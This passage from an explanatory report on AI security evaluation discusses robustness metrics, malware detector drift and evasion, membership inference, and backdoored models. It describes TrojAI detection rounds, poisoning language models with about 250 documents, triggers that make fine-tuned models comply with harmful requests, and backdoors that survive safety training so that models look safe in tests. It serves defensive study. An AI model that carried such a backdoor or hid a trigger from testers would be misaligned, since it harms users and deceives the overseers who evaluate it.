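*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes an earlier checklist by Carlini and others, which calls for varied attacks, a check that each attack has converged, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack covers the first two. Adaptive attacks still need a person who has studied the defence, and draft Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 doesn't call for one.

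### Certified accuracy, the bound from below

Certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct answer and a proof, limits robust accuracy from the other side. As Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, explain, formal verification gives lower bounds on robustness and attacks give upper bounds. An image may be robust without the method managing to prove it, so certified accuracy can only be too low:

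certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

One model on the RobustBench leaderboard has both a lower and an upper bound on its accuracy under attack. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. No future attack within the budget can push the model's accuracy on the test images below 32.24%. The leaderboard gives no such lower bound for the top model, which scores 73.71%.

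The certified model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and few buyers would accept that in exchange for a guaranteed accuracy under attack. An attacker who knows the leading model well may never reduce its accuracy to 32%, in which case that model, despite having no proof, is more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images.

A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside its budget. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but are still hard for a person to see. The defence then issues a certificate for the wrong answer. The certificate is mathematically correct, because the classifier gives the same wrong label to the images surrounding the altered one, but a user who trusts it is worse off than one who has no certificate.

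### Curves instead of single budgets

Most published figures refer to a single attack budget, and a different budget can change which of two models ranks higher. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) mentions an alternative to the standard metrics, Biggio and Roli's security evaluation curve, which plots a model's performance against attack strength. A tester can draw a separate curve for each level of attacker knowledge.

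Here are two invented models with the same clean accuracy:

| Budget (steps out of 255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 94% | 90% | 82% | 48% | 5% |
| Model B | 94% | 83% | 75% | 60% | 35% |

Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish model A from model B. A leaderboard that used an attack budget of 4 would rank A first by seven points, and one that used a budget of 8 would rank B first by twelve. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at a budget of about 5.5. Which model is safer depends on how much the attacker can change the image, so the buyer needs a threat model before reading the table.

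Averaging the height of each curve can rank A and B differently depending on the range. From 0 to 16, the average is 52% for A and 62% for B, but from 0 to 4 it is 89% for A and 84% for B. The AUC has a similar weakness, because it averages over operating points that the buyer will never use.

In practice, the ranking of two defenses can reverse as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares fast adversarial training methods under AutoAttack. At a budget of 8/255, R-FGSM reached 43.17% accuracy and FreeAT 40.23%. At 12/255, R-FGSM fell to 0%, while FreeAT kept 28.04%. Some researchers now routinely report results for several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives them for 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

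A curve can also reveal a faulty attack. The developers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, half the full range of every colour value. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier has to give all the grey pictures one label, which is right for only a tenth of them, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The developers took the curve's downward slope as evidence of real robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues saw that accuracy didn't fall far enough.

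### Do real attackers change pixels slightly?

Researchers largely concede Gilmer and colleagues' point that real attackers may not care about keeping their changes small. In slides for their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues describe the broad definition of adversarial examples, inputs crafted to fool a network, as correct but hard to formalize. They call the definition based on small changes "not complete" but "easy to formalize". In the paper, they note that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

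Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 is a poor predictor of how often attacks will succeed in practice. It could underestimate their success rate, because an attacker may make changes outside the budget. It could also overestimate it, because someone who holds a printed photograph up to a camera can't control individual pixels and may not have a copy of the model.

Robust accuracy still has some use in a security assessment. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones, so anyone with access to the pixels and the model will do at least as well as the test shows. If robust accuracy is 0%, as it is for the ordinary model on the leaderboard, the assessor learns that such an attacker can make the model misclassify every test image, which a clean test would not reveal. RobustBench also cites research linking robustness to small changes with robustness to unseen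 kinds of change.

The formula doesn't require the changes to be small, either. The maximum can be taken over any set of changes the tester can list. For a copyright filter, the set might be 21 crops, from 0% to 20% of the picture, each at three playback speeds and with or without mirroring, which makes 126 versions of every clip. A tester can try them all, so the result is the exact robust accuracy for that set on those clips instead of an upper bound. It doesn't cover changes outside the set, such as those made by filming a television screen.

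## Malware and intrusion detectors: rare attacks and changing attackers

Every wrong answer from a malware or intrusion detector is a security problem, either a missed attack or a false alarm. Test results for these detectors are hard to interpret because attacks are rare, malware changes over time, and attackers disguise what they send. An evaluator can account for the rarity of attacks by computing precision at the true base rate, and for changes in malware by testing on data from after the training period. Neither step shows how well the detector works against someone trying to evade it.

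### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision, the probability that a flagged case is an attack, follows from the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of all cases, a share b × r are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless cases that it flags. By Bayes' rule, precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

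The detector in the 10,000-file example has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In the table, both rates stay fixed while attacks become rarer.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per true alarm | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 1.1 | 98.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 | 98.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 111 | 99.00% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 | 99.00% |

The ROC curve is the same in all four rows, and accuracy even rises slightly as the alarms become useless.

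The calculation is simpler in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by r/f, which is 90 for this detector at any base rate. If the odds were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, they are 90 to 99,999 afterwards, or about 1 to 1,111. Raising recall to 100% would only increase the multiplier from 90 to 100. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000.

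### A small network with two intrusions a day

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to a small computer installation with a single security officer. He assumed it logs 1,000,000 audit records and faces two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, so this rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer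 would soon learn to ignore them because so few were real.

Most published test results at the time fell short of Axelsson's requirement. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times higher than it allowed. The best detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close by looking for known attack patterns. When the DARPA testers used attacks new to the detectors, detection rates fell sharply but false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic.

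His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and it depends on what counts as one case. The false positive rate does too, so it needs a stated unit. The detector with 100 false alarms a day has a false positive rate of 0.1% per event, but if the alarms come at random, about 98% of hours without an attack contain at least one.

Organizations rarely know their base rate precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates. It also notes that a defender can raise the effective base rate by checking only high-value decisions. A bank might call the customer back before a large transfer and accept more false alarms there than on routine calls.

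### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers published over a decade at four leading security conferences. They found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where developers use information they wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%. More than half the papers had an inadequate threat model, laboratory-only tests or unsuitable performance measures.

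The base-rate fallacy was fully present in only 10% of the papers. This may be an undercount, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear. Of the 49 researchers whose papers were reviewed and who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research.

Arp and colleagues then re-ran some well-known experiments. For DREBIN, a method of detecting Android malware, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with malicious ones from Google Play, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the share of malware missed rose more than fourfold. The address play.google.com had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. The classifier had partly learned to recognize the store, a channel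 effect like those TS 4213 warns about. A malware author could presumably exploit this by adding the address to an app.

In two other experiments, they compared neural networks with much simpler methods on the same data:

| Task | Method | AUC | Recall at a stated false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding vulnerable code | VulDeePecker, a neural network | 0.984 | 81.8% at 2.9% |
| Finding vulnerable code | Linear classifier | 0.986 | 96.3% at 2.9% |
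| Detecting the Mirai botnet | KITSUNE, a set of neural networks | 0.968 | 88.2% at 0.1% |
| Detecting the Mirai botnet | Counting packets | 0.998 | 99.6% at 0.1% |

The first two methods have almost the same AUC, but at the stated operating point VulDeePecker misses about five times as many vulnerable pieces of code as the other method. The packet counter raises an alarm when a ten-second window contains unusually many or few packets. It worked so well because the simulated attack was conspicuous and all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues conclude that KITSUNE's score on these data can't justify its complexity, but they don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on real networks.

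### What the ordinary measures do well

The standard measures are useful once a vendor states the operating point and the base rate. A buyer can use recall to estimate what share of ordinary attacks the detector will catch, and can multiply the false positive rate by the daily volume to get the expected number of false alarms per day. For detecting rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall. They also recommend computing the AUC only up to a false positive rate that the organization could tolerate, because nobody would run the detector above that rate.

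Precision alone can mislead when the data change. In *HIDBench* (2026), a test of language models as intrusion detectors, average precision fell from 83.9% on one DARPA dataset to 23.7% on the corresponding part of a later one. On another part it fell from 78.1% to 7.1%. *HIDBench* attributes less stable detection to interleaved attacks, but precision also falls when attacks become rarer, so these figures don't show how much worse the models became at recognizing attacks. Readers also need recall and the false positive rate, and *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that both have to come from the same detector, decision rule and test data.

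Precision also has to be calculated from the alarms an analyst would see. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited detectors that map how programs, files and network connections interact and flag suspicious points on the map. One of them, ThreaTrace, has a reported precision of 93.8%. Its scoring method counts a labelled attack point as detected if an alarm falls within two steps of it, and ignores false alarms that close to an attack. This turned 994 alarms into 12,847 detections. Someone who read "93.8%" would expect to find an attack behind nearly every alarm, but only seven of the 994 alarms were on points labelled as attacks, a precision of 0.7%. Some of the other alarms may still have helped an analyst find an attack, and Moon and colleagues don't assume the labels are complete.

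Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine implementations they inspected used the test labels to choose a model or threshold, which TS 4213 forbids. Another common rule sets the threshold at the highest score in a validation sample of harmless cases. If new harmless cases resemble that sample, a new case is as likely as any of the N cases in the sample to have the highest score, so it causes a false alarm with probability 1/(N + 1). The amount of validation data therefore determines the operating point. For one detector, using only part of the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464.

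### Testing on later data

Malware comes in families of closely related variants. Cross-validation mixes old and new files, so the training data usually include a variant of every test file. A deployed detector also has to classify files from families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. These changes in the incoming data, called concept drift, make the detector perform worse over time.

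Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, another Android malware detector, first with cross-validation and then by training on 2014 and testing on the following two years. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-validation, 10% malware | 91% | 83% |
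| Later data, 10% malware | 58% | 32% |
| Later data, 90% malware in training and testing | 94% | 96% |

The last row shows why putting the data in the right order isn't enough. If 90% of the test apps are malicious, a detector that flags every app has 90% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 94.7%. DREBIN did no better than that, and MaMaDroid did only slightly better. If 10% of the apps were malicious, flagging every app would give an F1 of 18%.

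Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a test. All training data must be older than the test data. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, because a classifier can otherwise tell them apart by signs of age, such as the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must match the real-world share, which they put at about 10% for Android, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%. Later work such as *DRMD* (2025) uses the same conditions.

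They also proposed a summary measure, the area under time (AUT). For N monthly scores F(1) to F(N), it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of [F(k) + F(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Area under time (AUT) is essentially the average height of the performance curve over the test period. DREBIN's AUT for F1 over 24 months was 0.58, while a neural network that used the same features reached 0.64. Yet DREBIN was better in the first few months, so a company that retrained often might prefer it. A two-year average doesn't show this, much as the AUC doesn't show performance at a particular threshold. A buyer should ask for the monthly figures, or for an AUT that covers only the time between updates.

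More recent results suggest that drift is still a serious problem. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025. These are the averages for LightGBM, a common decision-tree method, using features it can read without running the app:

| Test period | F1 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3% | 82.3% |
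| 2018–2025 | 35.7% | 84.0% |

Results varied widely from year to year, so the small differences between the last two periods may mean little. With an AUC of 84%, the detector still ranked most malware above most harmless apps. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore be due to a threshold that no longer suited the scores, a problem that AUC doesn't measure.

Few companies would leave a detector unchanged for twelve years. Kamol and colleagues also tested a method that selects 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains the detector on them. It scored 95.9% on apps from 2014 but 70.5% on those from 2018–2025, so retraining didn't prevent the decline. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

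Both Android studies left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, because their labels were uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues report that such apps made up about 13% of the collection they drew on. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, since a detector in use has to classify them too. Even a test in chronological order may therefore overstate performance by leaving out some of the hardest apps.

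### Files made to evade the detector

A test on later data includes some deliberate evasion, because malware authors had been adapting their files to the antivirus products of the time. But they had never seen the detector under test, so they weren't adapting to it. Once it is on the market, they can buy a copy and adjust their files until it no longer flags them. Recall then falls, and computing precision at the right base rate doesn't correct for this, because the formula still uses the recall measured in the test.

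*EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset of more than 3.2 million files, comes with a challenge set of evasive malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes this set as 6,315 malicious files that at first got past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. The detector released with the dataset catches 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test at a false positive rate of 1%, but substantially less in the challenge set. Those files had evaded other products, so an attacker who targeted this detector might evade it even more often.

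*More Is Never Less* (2026) separates drift from evasion by measuring attack success only on malware that the detector would have flagged before the attacker altered it. Malware that the detector misses even unaltered lowers the F1 score instead. Recall under attack is then ordinary recall multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. If drift reduces a detector's recall from 90% to 60% and an attacker can disguise 80% of the files it still catches, recall under attack is 60% × 20%, or 12%. If retraining restored ordinary recall to 90% and the attacker remained as successful, recall under attack would rise only to 18%.

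An attacker can also interfere with the retraining. To save labour, many systems have analysts label only the files that the detector classifies with low confidence. In one test in *More Is Never Less*, the attacker keeps altering each file until the detector classifies it as harmless with enough confidence that it isn't selected for labelling. The next version of the detector therefore learns nothing from that file.

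Defences from image recognition, such as adversarial training, may not transfer well to malware detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested adversarial training on a detector that adapts to drift, and describes itself as the first study of evasion against such detectors. Against an attack that modifies the program file itself, one form of the training brought only marginal gains and greatly reduced detection of ordinary malware. The detector was already surprisingly resistant to that attack without any defence, which the testers could not have learned from its results on unaltered files.

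## Backdoored models: attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples, or their labels, so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. For example, a malware author who can tamper with a detector's training data can change the detector itself, instead of having to alter each file to evade it.

Some poisoning attacks make the model less accurate. Ramirez and colleagues review an experiment in which relabelling carefully chosen training examples multiplied a classifier's error rate by 6 on handwritten digits, by 4.5 on spam and by 2.8 on breast cancer data. In another experiment, a single added example raised a digit classifier's error rate to between 15% and 20%. A developer who knows the model's baseline error rate will notice increases this large.

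A backdoor leaves a model's accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged. The attacker puts a trigger, such as a coloured patch or an odd phrase, into some training examples and pairs it with a chosen answer. The model learns this association alongside its normal task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which image classifiers did well on test data but misread a stop sign with a simple visual trigger on it.

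### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

In a hypothetical test, two classifiers sort the same 10,000 ordinary photographs into ten classes, with 1,000 photographs from each class. The second classifier has a backdoor that makes it output "bird" when a small yellow square appears in the corner of an image.

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on 10,000 ordinary images | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |
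| Answers "bird" on the 9,000 non-bird images, with the square added | 50 (0.6%) | 8,730 (97%) |

Precision, recall and AUC on the ordinary images could match as well. A few test images might contain a yellow square by chance, and each would reduce the backdoored model's correct answers by about 0.92 on average. The margin of error on 95% accuracy is about 43 images in 10,000, so the test set would need about 47 such images before the loss exceeded the margin. An attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary photographs rarely contain.

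Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, here 95%. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer, here 97%. Testers should exclude images that already belong to the attacker's class from the second figure. If the tester had included the 1,000 birds, even the clean model would have had an attack success rate of 10%, because correctly recognized birds would have counted as successful attacks.

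Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, but a buyer doesn't and can't try every possibility. A patch of four by four pixels in full colour has more than 10¹¹⁵ versions. Guessing the right patch may not be enough, because some triggers work only on one class of image, in one part of the picture or in one colour. A search may still succeed, since a model may also react to a pattern that only resembles the trigger, but it needs more than a test set.

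### What the poisoning survey attributes to ISO and NIST

Ramirez and colleagues name accuracy, precision, recall, the ROC curve and the area under it as the typical metrics for AI, and mention ISO and NIST among the bodies that have proposed such metrics. For ISO they cite a technical report that gives an overview of trustworthiness, and for NIST they cite its general web page on AI. For the list of metrics they cite a paper by Carlini and Wagner on evading detectors, not a standard.

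The attribution is reasonable for ISO, although the main document that supports it, TS 4213, came out a year after the survey. It is too strong for NIST, whose risk management framework leaves the choice of metrics to each organization. Neither body claims that these metrics suffice for a security assessment, so the survey is a poor source for that idea.

A bigger problem is that Ramirez and colleagues, in their survey, judge a poisoning attack by how much it reduces the model's performance, above all its accuracy. By that measure, the yellow-square backdoor would be a complete failure. They also recommend security evaluation curves, which could show how attack success grows with the amount of poisoned data, but again only someone who knew the trigger could draw the curve.

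### The TrojAI rounds

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger could instead use a tool that inspects the model. From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid teams to develop such tools through its TrojAI programme. IARPA said the aim was to detect "trojans", its word for backdoors, before anyone deployed the model. It assumed that an outside supplier had built the model and that the buyer had little or no access to the training data.

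NIST ran the programme's tests and maintains a public leaderboard of the results. With its partners, it trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Each round covered one type of model, starting with image classifiers in June 2020 and later including text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models. The teams received some of the models, with labels, to develop their tools. NIST withheld a test set and usually a third set, which it used to check whether a team had tuned its tool to the test set through repeated submissions.

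The teams never saw the test models. They sent in their software, and NIST ran it on machines with no network access. If NIST had sent out the models instead, a team could have examined them by hand, and its results would have shown little about its software.

In these tests the "positive" cases are backdoored models rather than malicious inputs. A tool reads a model and outputs a probability *p* that it has a backdoor. NIST first scored the tools mainly by cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the models:

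loss = −ln(*p*) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one

A lower loss is better, and a tool that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If a tool gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, the loss for that model is 2.3. At 0.999 it is 6.9, and at 1 it is infinite. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, so NIST eventually changed the primary metric to AUC, which depends only on how a tool ranks the models.

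A tool can score very differently on AUC and cross-entropy. Suppose it assigns every backdoored model a 0.4 probability of being backdoored and every clean model 0.3. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with equal numbers of each, its cross-entropy is 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. A buyer who rejected models at 0.5 or above would accept every backdoored model.

### Results by round

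Trigger inversion was the more successful of the two main methods. It searches for a small change that pushes many inputs towards the same answer, and treats an unusually effective change as a sign of a backdoor. The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for this method in eleven of the rounds, along with the cross-entropy of the team that achieved it.

| Round | Models in the test set | AUC | Cross-entropy |
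| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
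| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Most of these results are good, but they are the best from several teams. In the February 2021 round, another team's trigger inversion reached only 0.61. About half the test models had backdoors, so a detector would have lower precision for a buyer who rarely receives a backdoored model than it had in these tests.

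The other method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It was fast and reached an AUC of 0.99 on the Android malware detectors, which are small models, but it got worse as models grew. In the February 2023 object detection round its AUC was 0.75, against 0.93 for trigger inversion. On the network traffic classifiers its AUC was 0.72, about the same as for trigger inversion, so it ranked models better than chance. But its cross-entropy there was 0.97, which is worse than it would have scored by giving a probability of 0.5 every time.

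The perfect score on language models calls for some caution because the test set had only twelve models. If six of them had backdoors, a tool that catches only 61% of backdoored models in the long run would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

These backdoors were also fairly easy to find. The trigger and the response were fixed phrases, and once the model had produced the first word of either phrase, the rest tended to follow. BAIT, a tool from one of the winning teams, exploits this by trying every item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checking whether a whole sentence follows with suspiciously high probability. It can therefore find the attacker's sentence without knowing the trigger. Its developers report an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves.

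NIST and its partners later made the backdoors subtler. In one case the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, in different words each time. Searching for one fixed sentence seems less suited to detecting such a backdoor.

### Unfamiliar triggers and weak backdoors

Reese and colleagues conclude that detection tools easily overfit to the models they were developed on, or to the characteristics of one round, which can limit how well they work on other types of backdoor. Many tools worked on new model architectures and new source data but were extremely sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and to training settings such as the learning rate.

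The evaluators ran the tools from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's December 2020 tool did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February 2021 tools did well on the February 2021 and August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 models, so experience with several rounds seems to have helped. The rounds probably differed in more than their triggers, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from unfamiliar triggers.

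Trigger inversion generally assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. A sepia filter over the whole picture breaks that assumption. A similar problem appeared in a 2024 competition, where tools had to reconstruct triggers as pictures and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. The TrojAI evaluators entered a tool designed mainly for patches. With its reconstructions, 92% of participants correctly identified a clownfish patch, but the average for the four triggers that changed the texture of the whole image was 12.5%, the same as guessing. The tool also did well on some triggers that weren't patches, including a real fork in the photograph (85%).

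A tool can also fail because the backdoor is weak. Backdoored models in the April 2024 language model test had to have an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. The evaluators later took the four tools that had achieved a perfect AUC and tried them on twelve models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst tool did little better than random guessing. In the same kind of test for a question-answering round, the AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05, so weak backdoors aren't always much harder to find.

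Weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as the malware author with fifty files. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

False alarms were also a persistent problem, though some may deserve attention. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may classify anything on grass as a cow. An attacker could exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. NIST labels such a model "clean", so a tool that flags it loses points.

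### Removing a backdoor

Later rounds tested tools that repair a model instead of judging it. Here NIST knew the triggers and could combine clean accuracy and attack success in one score, which it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

If a repair reduces the attack success rate of the invented bird model from 97% to 9.7% and its accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or 0.85. For a model that was clean from the start, the first factor is set to 1.

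Here too, a single score leaves out a lot. A tool that does nothing scores 1 on every clean model and 0 on every backdoored one. In one language model round, the leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and after its repairs the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The entry that suppressed triggers most got this down to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so they had lost nearly all the knowledge the test measures. Reese and colleagues consider removing backdoors completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem.

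### How few documents a language model needs

An attacker may be able to poison a language model by publishing text on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

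Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

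For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, as in an earlier study, would have to place about 155,000 documents of the same length. Spot checks are unlikely to find any of the 250. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who reads 10,000 at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues reported clean accuracy, attack success rate and near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar but wrong trigger. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high, which helps the attacker because a tester who guesses almost the right phrase will see nothing unusual.

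The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The trigger there made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack succeeded. The poisoned models also did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained only on clean data.

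These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor inserted during the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training.

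Other evidence on whether backdoors survive is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. However, the researchers had not planted them during the first stage of training. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. Such a model can look safer in tests that don't include the trigger, even though the backdoor still works.

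## Leaks of training data: what the area under the ROC curve hides

Membership inference is the simplest attack in the privacy compromise category of NIST's taxonomy. The attacker already has a record and wants to find out whether it was in the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its HIV patients' records to predict which of them will develop kidney problems, and lets other clinics query it. An insurer knows an applicant's age, weight and routine blood values, and whether the applicant has kidney problems. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If the model's answer convinces the insurer that the applicant's record was in the training data, the insurer has learned that the applicant has HIV.

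The model's accuracy on new patients doesn't measure this leak, though a gap between training and test accuracy can be a sign of it. If the model is right about 100% of its training records and 92% of new ones, an attacker can guess "member" when the model is right and "non-member" when it is wrong. These guesses are correct for every member and 8% of non-members, so the attacker's accuracy on equal numbers of each is 54%.

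*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gap between a model's training and test accuracy is only a rough hint of its vulnerability to these attacks. Among the image classifiers trained for the paper, some had identical gaps, yet one of these was 100 times as vulnerable as another. More accurate models also tended to be easier to attack, so a buyer who picks the model with the best test accuracy may be picking one that leaks more.

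### An AUC of 0.505

The attack is a classifier, with members as the positive cases. Researchers therefore used to judge attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members (balanced accuracy), or by AUC. An AUC near 0.5 seemed to mean that the model leaked almost nothing about its training data.

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. A member from the identified 1% always scores higher than a random non-member, and any other member does half the time. The AUC, the chance of ranking such a pair correctly, is therefore

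AUC = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

If the developers trained the model on a million records, this attack exposes 10,000 people without a single false alarm.

Another attack with the same AUC might expose nobody. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve whose mean is just 0.018 standard deviations higher for members than for non-members. The table compares the two attacks on a million members and a million non-members, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

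| | Certain about 1% of members | Slightly better than guessing on everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Members flagged | 10,990 | about 1,060 |
| Non-members flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Carlini and colleagues use a similar example, in which the attack identifies 0.1% of members. They put its AUC at about 51%, but the formula above gives 50.05%, which strengthens their case.

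### Recall at a very low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes a few patients, even if it reveals nothing about the others, so privacy shouldn't be measured by averages. The AUC also includes performance at false positive rates above 50%, where an attack is useless. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but the insurer loses little by missing some patients and a lot by being wrong about the ones it singles out.

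They demonstrate the problem with an attack by Yeom and others, which flags every record on which the model's loss is low. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which in the hospital example would be people who were not in the data.

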